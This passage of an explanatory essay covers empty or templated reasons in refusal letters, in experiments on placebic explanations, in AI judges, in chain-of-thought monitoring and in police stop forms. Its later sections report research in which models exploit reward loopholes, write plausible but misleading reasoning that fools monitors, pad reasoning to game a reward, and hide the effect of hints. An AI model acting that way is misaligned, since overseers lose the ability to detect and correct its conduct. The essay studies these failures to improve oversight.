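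American lending rules show how hard it is to set a sensible limit on the number of reasons. Arunkumar V points out that, according to official guidance, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. But a refusal letter that follows this advice can leave out a fifth ground on which the bank will refuse the next application. The letter could at least say that other grounds apply.

In the three benefit systems, applicants could do nothing to change between 45% and 86% of refusals with several grounds, because a fixed fact such as citizenship or an old conviction was enough by itself for refusal. These applicants need to be told that reapplying is pointless, but the study did not measure whether models' explanations include this.

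## Do readers notice empty reasons?

An empty refusal letter does less harm if the recipient notices that it is empty and asks for a proper one. Researchers have tested whether readers notice, mostly with *vacuous* (or *placebic*) explanations, which have the form of a reason but give no information about the case. The results depend heavily on who is reading and what they have to use the explanation for.

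### A favor at the photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment. The subjects were 120 people about to use a library copier at the City University of New York. An experimenter walked up to each and said, "Excuse me, I have 5 (or 20) pages. May I use the xerox machine?" Some people heard only this request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

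| Favor | No reason | Vacuous reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favor if the request includes any reason at all. On their account, people think about the reason only when agreeing takes some effort.

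Later writers often cite only the top row. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in 2003 that people accepted almost any request that had the form of an explanation. But the linguist Mark Liberman pointed out in Language Log's *Generalization and truth* that people refused requests with an empty reason half the time overall, and 76% of the time when the favor was large.

Even the top row is weak evidence, because the gap between no reason and a vacuous one is only five people. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, Gelman (2024) puts the difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. The evidence that vacuous reasons work for small favors but not for large ones is weaker still, with an estimated difference of 33 points and a standard error of 19. Langer and colleagues relied on that claim in 1985 when they replied to a critic that "People are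 sometimes mindful and sometimes not."

The critic was the psychologist Valerie Folkes. In her *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), experimenters again asked to go first at copiers, but gave different reasons. Among 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". People who responded only to the word "because" would have treated the two requests alike. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the 1978 results, and Folkes concluded that people do think about what they hear.

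This is good evidence that people can tell a poor reason from a good one, but "I don't want to wait" isn't empty. The listener learns from it that the person asking has no special need. Someone could react to that and still accept "I have to make copies" when little is at stake.

Agreeing to a favor is also weak evidence that someone failed to notice an empty reason. Liberman suggests that the vacuous request was so odd that people may have agreed out of pity or to avoid an argument. In another of the 1978 experiments, Langer and colleagues sent 40 secretaries a memo containing only a request to return it to a room that didn't exist. Nine of the ten who got it in the usual style of office memos returned it, as did 18 of the 30 who got it in other styles. Some of them may also have seen that the memo was pointless but returned it because that took less effort than asking about it.

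A later trial found no benefit from adding a weak reason. *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, in which teenagers received text reminders to wear a motion sensor. Some reminders included a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". According to a summary by Irrational Labs, a behavioral-science firm, the teenagers who got reasons wore the sensor no more than those who got plain reminders.

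### Explanations from software

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the copier experiment to a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw vacuous ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations, which described how the app used the mother's details to calculate calories and nutrients.

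Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", from 1 to 5. The median was 3 without explanations, 4 with vacuous ones and 5 with real ones. On the other four trust questions, the median was 4 with both vacuous and real explanations. Eight of the ten people in each of these two groups agreed that the scope and content of the explanations were just right.

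When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did. Eiband and colleagues had told the group given vacuous explanations that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The appeal to the algorithm is empty, but the four people in this group who chose the salad may have been responding to the promise of the best result, since they all said they wanted that for the mother. Each group had ten people, and Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them for statistical significance.

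*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment that measured learning as well as opinion. 189 people in the United States chose the best age for imaginary retirees to claim Social Security, the public pension. Retirees who claim later get larger monthly payments, but for fewer years. Everyone practiced on ten problems and saw the right answer after each one. A third of the participants saw only the answer. Another third also got a vacuous explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest also got an explanation, but one they could use on other problems, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later".

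Everyone then solved ten new problems without help, for a bonus. Answers were off by an average of 2.52 years in the group that had read useful explanations, 3.05 in the group that had read vacuous ones and 2.87 in the group that had read none. The vacuous group did no better than the group with no explanations, and its answers were significantly less accurate than the useful group's. The difference in accuracy between the useful group and the group with no explanations was not statistically significant, but the useful group earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups.

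Readers hardly noticed the difference between useful and vacuous explanations. The two groups that got explanations were about equally satisfied with the software agent, with scores within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. But only one of the three statements behind that score was about the explanations, and the other two were about whether people had enjoyed the agent. Participants rated the useful explanations as slightly more helpful, though the difference was not significant. People who did better on the test also rated the explanations as more helpful. People who got vacuous explanations were no happier with the practice session than people who got none, contrary to what Shymanski and colleagues had predicted.

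In both experiments, each person saw only one kind of explanation. The raters hired by Sun and colleagues compared explanations side by side and rarely chose the empty ones. An empty explanation is probably much easier to notice next to a better one, but an applicant like Costa gets only one letter.

Explanations can also reduce trust, especially when they look wrong rather than just empty. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations never raised people's stated trust in a classifier. Explanations that didn't reflect how the classifier worked lowered trust in one that was right 76% of the time.

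Even plausible explanations can fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's prediction to help them. Fewer people followed the prediction when it came with plausible explanations that didn't reflect how the AI had reached it than when it came with no explanation.

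### Model judges that look at images

The reader of an explanation is now often another model. The judges discussed earlier wrote their own reasons, some of them possibly generic, but *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how judges react to reasons written by another model. In its benchmark, JUPE, 14 image-reading models each saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer as definitely right, probably right, probably wrong or definitely wrong. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models see things that aren't there, and 96 of the proposed answers were wrong.

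Cai and colleagues kept each answer the same and changed only the accompanying text. Some texts supported that answer with an ordinary justification, a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) or a deliberately persuasive argument. The vacuous text began, "After carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors", and never mentioned anything in the image. Another text was the reasoning for a different question in the same field, a swap like the one in the matching test. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

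| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Vacuous text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 |

Judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when they were given a plausible explanation written for the answer. They also rejected right answers less often, so the explanations had made them more lenient in general.

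Two quantities separate leniency from skill. Suppose a judge privately scores how likely each answer is to be right and accepts every answer whose score is above a cut-off. *Discriminability* (d′) is how far apart the typical scores of wrong and right answers are. The *decision criterion* (c) is where the judge sets the cut-off, and a lower c means that it accepts more. If W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects, then

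d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, the model Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 40.6% of wrong answers and 20.7% of right ones when it saw no explanation. With ordinary justifications, it rejected 17.7% and 4.8%. Its criterion fell from −0.53 to −1.30, while its discriminability rose only from 0.58 to 0.74. On average over all the judges, plausible explanations lowered the criterion clearly but had no clear effect on discriminability.

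Overall accuracy fell by less than two points despite this change, because judges also accepted more right answers, which offset most of the extra wrong answers they accepted. Even when judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", they later accepted it 36% to 39% of the time if it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% if it came with vacuous text.

Persuasive arguments worked no better than ordinary justifications. Cai and colleagues tried 41 techniques, from threats to flattery, and found no link between how much rhetoric a technique added and how much it swayed the judges. On another set of questions, so easy that the judges got 93% right on their own, persuasive arguments still lowered the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 84% to 77%.

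The effect varied widely between models. The eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often, while two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected them slightly or considerably more often. Cai and colleagues ran all the judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so the judges might do better with more reasoning. But asking them to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect.

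Vacuous text made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. Reasoning from another question had a much stronger effect. Judges rejected 32 percentage points more of the wrong answers but also 31 points more of the right ones, apparently because they held the irrelevant text against the answer. By the rates in the table, their overall accuracy would have risen from 58% to 61%, but only because they had already been accepting too many answers.

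People also notice such text when asked to look for it. Four annotators rated how well a sample of the explanations read as reasoning for the proposed answer. Plausible explanations averaged about 4.5 out of 5, while both vacuous and mismatched ones scored below 2. The sample had only about a dozen explanations of each kind, but the gap is large.

### The risk in rewarding specificity

In this setting, specific but wrong reasons did more harm than empty ones. That is a problem for anyone who pays labelers or trains models to give specific explanations. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. At JUPE's average rates, a judge would accept 67 of the answers if the model gave no explanations and 79 if it gave ordinary justifications. The model would seem to have improved, although it still got 50 right.

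A writer who needs a judge's approval already has some reason to avoid empty text. If the developer also rewards detail, the easiest way for a model to earn that reward may be to invent convincing details for whatever answer it has given. The developer therefore has to check whether the details are true and the answer is right, and score both separately from specificity.

Judges in JUPE seem to respond to details that fit the question and support the answer. The plausible explanations were more specific than the vacuous text and, unlike it, argued for the answer, so either difference could have made judges more lenient. Reasoning taken from other questions was also specific, but it made judges stricter, so JUPE doesn't show that detail alone makes them lenient. In a related test with 12 of the judges, justifications lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%. Drawing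 a red box around the object named in the answer, which made the claim more precise but no truer, lowered the rate further, to 50.3%.

Some instructions helped judges reject wrong answers. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised their rejection of wrong ones by 25% relative to explanations alone, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. The effect varied by model. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point, so a developer would have to test any such instruction on the judge they plan to use.

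### Why one average would mislead

Averaging these experiments into a single estimate of how well empty reasons work would be a mistake, because the readers had different tasks and the average would describe none of them. People at the copier were deciding whether to do a stranger a favor, and neither choice was incorrect. Diet app users were reporting an impression, and people studying pension rules were trying to learn them. Model judges had to decide whether a claim was true, given the evidence. An empty reason may have won over a few people at the copier, but it taught the people studying pensions nothing and made the model judges slightly less likely to accept a claim.

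Who readers think wrote an explanation may also matter. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Bingjie Liu in which vacuous explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. In another study they describe, by Lee and colleagues, vacuous explanations made human moderators of online comments seem less biased, but not AI moderators. If that pattern holds, an empty letter signed by a loan officer could be more reassuring than the same letter from a chatbot.

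None of these experiments gave a letter with empty reasons to someone who had just been refused a loan or a visa. The large favor in the copier experiment comes closest, because the listener had something to lose, and there an empty reason worked no better than no reason. But only 25 people heard the empty reason, and they stood to lose a few minutes at most.

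## What does templated reasoning mean for overseeing a model?

An AI agent working on a task usually writes a chain of thought before it acts, and its developer can have another model, a *monitor*, read that text for signs of trouble. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this one of the most effective tools for overseeing current systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out that an agent's actions alone may not show, for example, whether it failed a safety test on purpose or because it lacked the skill.

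Suppose the bank gives its loan files to an AI agent, which must check each applicant's identity before deciding. If the agent writes "Let me review this application carefully" on every file, the text reveals nothing about how it handled any of them, and the bank has to rely on watching the agent's actions. The bank may not realize this, because the monitor reports "no problem found" whether the text is empty boilerplate or a detailed and innocent explanation. The bank's records would then overstate how much anyone had checked.

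Whether the reasoning is boilerplate is only one of the things the bank needs to know:

- Does the reasoning depend on the case?
- Did it contribute to the answer?
- Does it tell a reader what the agent will do?

An explanation can be specific to a case without having influenced the decision or disclosing what the agent is about to do. For example, the agent might write a paragraph about Costa's three missed payments after it had already decided to refuse. The paragraph might also leave out that the agent was about to skip the identity check.

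### Information about the case and about behavior

A matching test shows whether the reasoning (Z) depends on the input (X), and *RAGEN-2* estimates the mutual information I(X;Z), which measures that dependence in bits. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studies a different quantity, I(Y;Z | X), where Y is whatever the monitor is looking for, such as whether the agent cheated. It measures how much, on average, the reasoning reveals about Y to someone who already has the input.

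Suppose the agent handles four equally likely files and skips the identity check on a random half of its runs, regardless of which file it has.

| What the agent writes | Information about the case (bits) | Information about behavior (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The same stock sentence every time | 0 | 0 |
| Only the applicant's own problem, such as missed payments | 2 | 0 |
| Only whether it will run or skip the identity check | 0 | 1 |
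| The applicant's problem and whether it will run the check | 2 | 1 |

An agent that writes only about the applicant's problem would pass any matching test, but its reasoning would be useless for catching skipped checks. If the agent wrote only about the identity check, a monitor could use its reasoning to catch every skipped check, even though the text would be boilerplate with respect to the loan file and would fail the matching test completely.

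The earlier identity for the variety of the reasoning can be split further:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z | X) + H(Z | X,Y)

The earlier version included information about behavior in the leftover variety. All of that variety was noise in style 4 of the loan letters, but here it could be the most useful part of the text.

Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise the accuracy of even a perfect monitor, compared with seeing only the input, by at most

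√(2 × I(Y;Z | X))

If the reasoning carries 0.02 bits about cheating, for example, reading it can add at most 20 percentage points. For the reasoning to help a monitor, I(O;Z | X), the information it carries about the agent's whole output O, must be above zero, but that isn't enough. Reasoning about a program might reveal which variable names the code will use but not whether the code cheats.

The measure excludes anything a perfect observer could have predicted from the input. If the agent skipped the check for every applicant from one branch and wrote that it had, I(Y;Z | X) would be zero, because someone who knew the agent completely could have predicted this from the file. No real overseer knows an agent that well, so the admission would still be useful. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out practical advantages of this kind.

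### How training changed the reasoning

Anwar and colleagues then trained small models, mostly with 7 billion parameters, in settings where a loophole let them earn the reward without doing the task. In a coding task, a program could pass the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. In a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number. In the third task, models translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, but the checker tested only whether the result compiled, so a trivial statement would pass. A monitor read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was using the loophole.

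The monitor's accuracy fell sharply in mathematics and Lean even when the reward depended only on the task. The models wrote what looked like real work, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. Such reasoning would probably do well in a matching test because the steps are specific to the problem. When the researchers also rewarded models for satisfying the monitor, its accuracy fell further in all three settings.

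They then added a reward for I(O;Z | X). The model attempts each prompt 16 times, and the reward compares an output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after the reasoning from all 16 attempts. The calculation resembles the one in *RAGEN-2*, but it matches outputs to reasoning instead of reasoning to prompts. With this reward, the monitor stayed accurate, though less consistently in Lean. Models stopped using the loophole in coding, never took it up in mathematics and used it less in Lean.

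A model judge rated the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4 on two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). *Legibility* is how easily a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The table gives the coverage scores.

| What earned a reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
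|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| The task and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| The task, satisfying the monitor and information about the output | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility scores were above 3.9 for every model, including those whose reasoning misled the monitor, so clear prose doesn't mean the reasoning can be trusted. Coverage is a better guide, but it can also be misleading. In mathematics, coverage rose from 2.13 to 3.27 when models were also rewarded for satisfying the monitor, even though the monitor became less accurate.

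A model could easily earn the information reward by copying its answer into its reasoning, as a mail-merge letter copies in the applicant's name. When Anwar and colleagues told a larger model that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers, the share of its reasoning texts that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. The information estimate rose less, from 0.051 to 0.064.

The information measure was not reliable in every domain. With the monitor reward, it correlated strongly with the monitor's accuracy in coding and mathematics (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87), but hardly at all in Lean. Still, the results support the view that developers can train for monitorability, as the title of a later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), also claims.

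### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Even reasoning that fits the case may have contributed nothing to the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, settled on their answers to multiple-choice questions. They took the reasoning up to successive points and tried to predict the final answer from each point in three ways:

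- A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, predicted which option the model would eventually choose.
- *Forced answering* interrupted the model and made it choose immediately.
- A text monitor read only the reasoning so far and either named the answer that the model had committed to or replied that it couldn't tell.

If the probe and the forced answers are accurate long before the monitor is, the model has settled on an answer before its text shows it. Boppana and colleagues call the text in between *performative*. On a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor became accurate later. On graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together.

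The score is the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises and how fast the monitor's does. A score near zero means information about the answer appears in the text at about the same pace as in the model's internal state.

| Model | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

These scores compare only pace, so they don't measure what share of the reasoning was for show. A probe with a constant lead over the monitor would also produce a score of zero, and on the science questions the probe did have some lead. GPT-OSS scored 0.227, so the text can fall behind even when the question is hard.

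In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. This text probably did little to produce the answer, even though a reader could easily match it to its question and a monitor that kept reading would find the answer in it.

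Later reasoning can still change the answer after the probe favors one option early. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe favored an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer. Across DeepSeek-R1's recall answers, such reconsiderations, realizations and reversals were about half as frequent per step when the probe had been at least 90% confident throughout. They seem to reflect real uncertainty more often than habit, although Boppana and colleagues found that changes in the text didn't consistently come before or after changes inside the model.

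In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at individual reasoning steps in nine open models on seven sets of problems. At each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model had reached the correct answer and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches their software detected, the estimate from the activations had stopped changing but the written reasoning continued.

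Interventions on the reasoning gave better evidence than timing alone. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps left the model's final accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps made almost no difference to accuracy, while replacing other steps did more harm. Much of this text was evidently not needed for the answer. It is also hard to spot by reading. When three model judges saw only the text, they labeled 82% of the cases they inspected as a different kind of mismatch.

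The percentages are less precise than they look. The internal estimate tracks the correct answer, so a model that settled early on a wrong answer would count as undecided. One step can also trigger several of the mismatch detectors. The reasoning was still of some use overall. Writing it out tended to improve accuracy most on the problems where the text and the internal estimate agreed least, although one set of planning puzzles accounts for much of that pattern.

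### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested this with artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. In one problem, each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a marsh, and the solver must add up each manatee's organs. A solution that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the right total with correct arithmetic, but the derivation is invalid.

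In one study, small models were trained from scratch on only valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23, which was longer than any training problem. Just over half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations passed every check of form and arithmetic, so a reader would have had to compare them with the problem to find the fault. A matching test would probably miss most of them too, because they nearly always refer to quantities from the right problem.

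In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues randomly swapped the training solutions among unrelated problems. This deliberately creates template collapse, because the training doesn't reward the model for making its solution depend on the problem. The model still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, even though every solution it wrote belonged to a different problem. The 82% comes mostly from short problems, and a model trained to give only answers got 88%. The swapped solutions apparently contributed nothing, and checking the answers would not have revealed this.

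Unreadable text can also help a model solve problems. When the researchers scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in each training solution into word fragments, the model learned to write scrambled text too. It scored 75% on 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no solution. These are tiny models on artificial problems, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extending the percentages to frontier systems.

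### Do faithfulness scores measure faithfulness?

An overseer might prefer a single score for whether a model's reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A common method removes one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes. If the probability changes a lot, the answer seems to depend on the stated steps, and the reasoning is scored as more faithful.

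*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared such scores with human labels. It reports how often a score ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful text as less faithful than a randomly chosen faithful one. The step-removal score did so only 35% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas an answer that rests on a made-up justification collapses without it.

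Knowing only whether an answer was wrong worked much better, at 70%, because 69% of the texts people had labeled unfaithful led to wrong answers. A model judge that saw the question and the reasoning, but not the correct answer, did best at 78%. The judge reached 83% when the answer was correct but only 68% when the answer was wrong, so it did worse on the group that contained most of the unfaithful reasoning.

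Human labels are judgments about a process nobody observed directly, but Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in texts where they had influenced the model themselves with a hint. They also cite a study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues in which similar scores did worse than chance on cases where the truth was known. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes a related failure. The researchers knew from an outside criterion how two models should rank, and a measure based on removing the reasoning clearly separated the models but put them in the wrong order. Other measures in the paper ranked them correctly, so the problem lies with particular scores. A developer should test a score on known cases before relying on it.

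### How monitorable are frontier models?

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing directly whether a monitor gets the right answer. OpenAI's system card describes such tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues. An agent does a task, a monitor answers a question about what the agent did, and the testers compare the monitor's answer with the known answer. In some tests, they add a hint to the agent's prompt, and the monitor must say whether it affected the agent's answer. In others, the monitor must say which steps the agent took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the agent's output has some property, such as cheating.

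According to OpenAI, monitors in these tests do substantially better when they can read the chain of thought than when they see only actions, and longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that several frontier models scored high for legibility and coverage on difficult problems. They present their scores as a measure of ordinary behavior that can't replace tests of models trying to avoid detection.

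OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence. More of the reasoning was also empty or nearly empty. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and the previous model narrowed when both wrote long reasoning.

In two of the tests, though, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote more. The testers' change to the prompt shifted its answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. In one of these tests, which used health questions involving a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than its predecessor's did. A reader could therefore sometimes learn more from the answer than from the reasoning.

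Other developers have reported difficulties too. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's statement that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging compared to past models", although its reasoning remains legible and informative. They add that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its own models. The companies mostly use different private tests, so outsiders can't tell whose models are easiest to monitor.

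### When the reasoning is informative but the monitor fails

A monitor can also fail because the case is too hard for it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether pieces of code had security flaws, then had a jury of three OpenAI models grade each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer. It gave the right grade to 42% of the main model's analyses, while grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury marked only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

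In one case, the model claimed that null characters in a text would cause a memory overflow, and the jury unanimously accepted the claim even though it was wrong. Two human reviewers with the same materials agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the jury, so the materials did contain usable evidence. Anwar and colleagues call this *elicitation error*, where the monitor has the information but can't make the right judgment from it. They distinguish it from an *information gap*, where the monitor can't work out from the reasoning what the agent will do.

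To check whether the stated reasoning mattered to the model, Li, Ma and colleagues suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with five to 11 when they suppressed random signals. The result is modest evidence of faithfulness, and the jury was grading technical correctness rather than noticing misconduct. Still, the study shows why a developer shouldn't assume that the reasoning is unfaithful whenever a monitor fails.

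In their other experiment, models often switched to a wrong answer when the prompt attributed it to an expert. A monitor identified all 22 selected cases correctly, but a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the result doesn't show whether the reasoning was useful. Seven attempts failed to find a compact mechanism inside the model that produced the switch. Li, Ma and colleagues therefore want anyone who makes a claim about overseeing reasoning to state which property they tested, on what text, and which links between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict they assumed.

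### What a boilerplate detector can add

A boilerplate detector would be most useful for finding reasoning that contains nothing a monitor can use. Much of Astra's decline came from very short or empty reasoning, which software can easily flag. The bank could then record those runs as unchecked instead of "no problem found" and have a person or another monitor examine the agent's actions. During training, a falling matching score could be an early warning, as in *RAGEN-2*.

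A flag is only a reason to look further, because a matching test would also flag the agent that writes only about the identity check. A different shuffle could test whether the reasoning carries information about the agent's behavior. The bank would run the agent many times on the same file, collect runs in which it skipped the check and runs in which it didn't, and swap the reasoning among them. If the monitor judged the runs just as accurately after the swap, the reasoning had added nothing useful to what was in the file. Using one file throughout has the same purpose as using only refusals in the matching test for letters. The test needs a reliable record of what the agent did, so it covers only misconduct that the bank can already detect.

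Reasoning can pass either test and still be dishonest. Anwar and colleagues' mathematics models wrote correct steps for the right problem before using the loophole, and Astra's independent-looking rationales did address the question. A detector that scores text on how well it fits the case would pass both. To tell whether such reasoning is honest, an overseer needs evidence from outside the text, such as whether the answer changes when someone removes a hint. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra accordingly calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. For identity checks, the bank can more simply compare what the agent wrote with the log of checks it ran.

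## What makes stated reasons more specific?

The tests described so far detect boilerplate after someone has written it. To prevent it, organizations have redesigned forms, had software comment on drafts, changed who sees the reasons, and trained models to write more informative text. All of these remedies can add detail, but the detail isn't always specific to the case, as happened when New York replaced the checkboxes on its police forms.

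### From checkboxes to an officer's own words

In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, the 2013 ruling on remedies for unlawful stops, Judge Scheindlin wrote that officers often ticked the boxes on the stop form "by rote", which made it easy to justify a stop afterwards. She ordered the police to add a section to the form where officers explain the stop in their own words, and another where they explain any frisk. An officer who cited a furtive movement would have to describe it and say why it was suspicious. An expert had testified that this would rarely take more than three lines.

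After a 90-day pilot, the police adopted a new form on June 27, 2016. *Fourth Report of the Independent Monitor* (Zimroth, 2016) reports that the form had the two narrative sections and no longer had boxes for furtive movement, high-crime areas or suspicious bulges. The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights wrote that these three phrases had taken their place in "the dustbin of history". Supervisors also had to record whether each stop had a sufficient basis.

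*Twenty-third Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2025) audited stops from 2023 and found that one anti-gun team had apparently relied on stock language in the narratives of 47 of 66 reports. The same supervisor had approved all 66. One officer wrote in three reports that a jacket pocket showed a circular imprint resembling the "craftmanship of a revolver". The body-camera videos didn't show the behavior the officer described.

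*Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2026) gives another example. Two officers on one team reported stops 18 minutes apart. In both reports, the suspicious object was "at least 3 inches long and dense" and weighed down the man's clothing. The police felt no weapon on one man and found a toy pistol on the other.

These reports would score well on a count of specific details because they give times, clothing and a measurement. A reader could match each one to its video by the clothes alone. But the part meant to justify the stop is nearly the same in both.

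The audits can't show whether the new form improved officers' reasons overall, because neither compares the narratives with what officers wrote before 2016. The figure of 47 in 66 also comes from only one team, Denerstein chose the other examples to illustrate the problem, and the audit found fewer such problems among ordinary patrol officers.

The form did make some false reasons easier to expose, because an auditor can check the video for a three-inch object but can't disprove a tick beside "suspicious bulge". Denerstein's team audited 397 reports of stops made in 2023 and judged 87 of the stops unlawful. In 63 of those 87, the narrative was inconsistent with the video.

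The monitor accepts a narrative unless the video clearly contradicts it, which weakens this check. Phrases such as "L-shaped object" are enough to justify a stop if they are true, so a stock phrase can raise the measured share of lawful stops. That share was 83% for the specialized units in 2025 and 94% for other officers. In the same sample, the specialized units made 365 stops on their own initiative for suspected weapon possession, and only 29 of those stops (8%) led to an arrest for that offense. Such a low rate is a reason to doubt the descriptions, although an officer can honestly mistake a phone under a coat for a gun.

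### A randomized trial at ICLR 2025

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested a different remedy, LLM feedback, on referees at ICLR. They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups and selected none of the reviews in the first group for feedback, a random half in the second and all of them in the third. This gave 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls.

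About an hour after a referee submitted a selected review, software posted suggestions that only the referee and the program chairs could see. The referee could ignore them. The software looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It used the model Claude Sonnet 3.5 in five roles. Two wrote suggestions separately, and the others merged them, removed errors and quibbles, and formatted the result.

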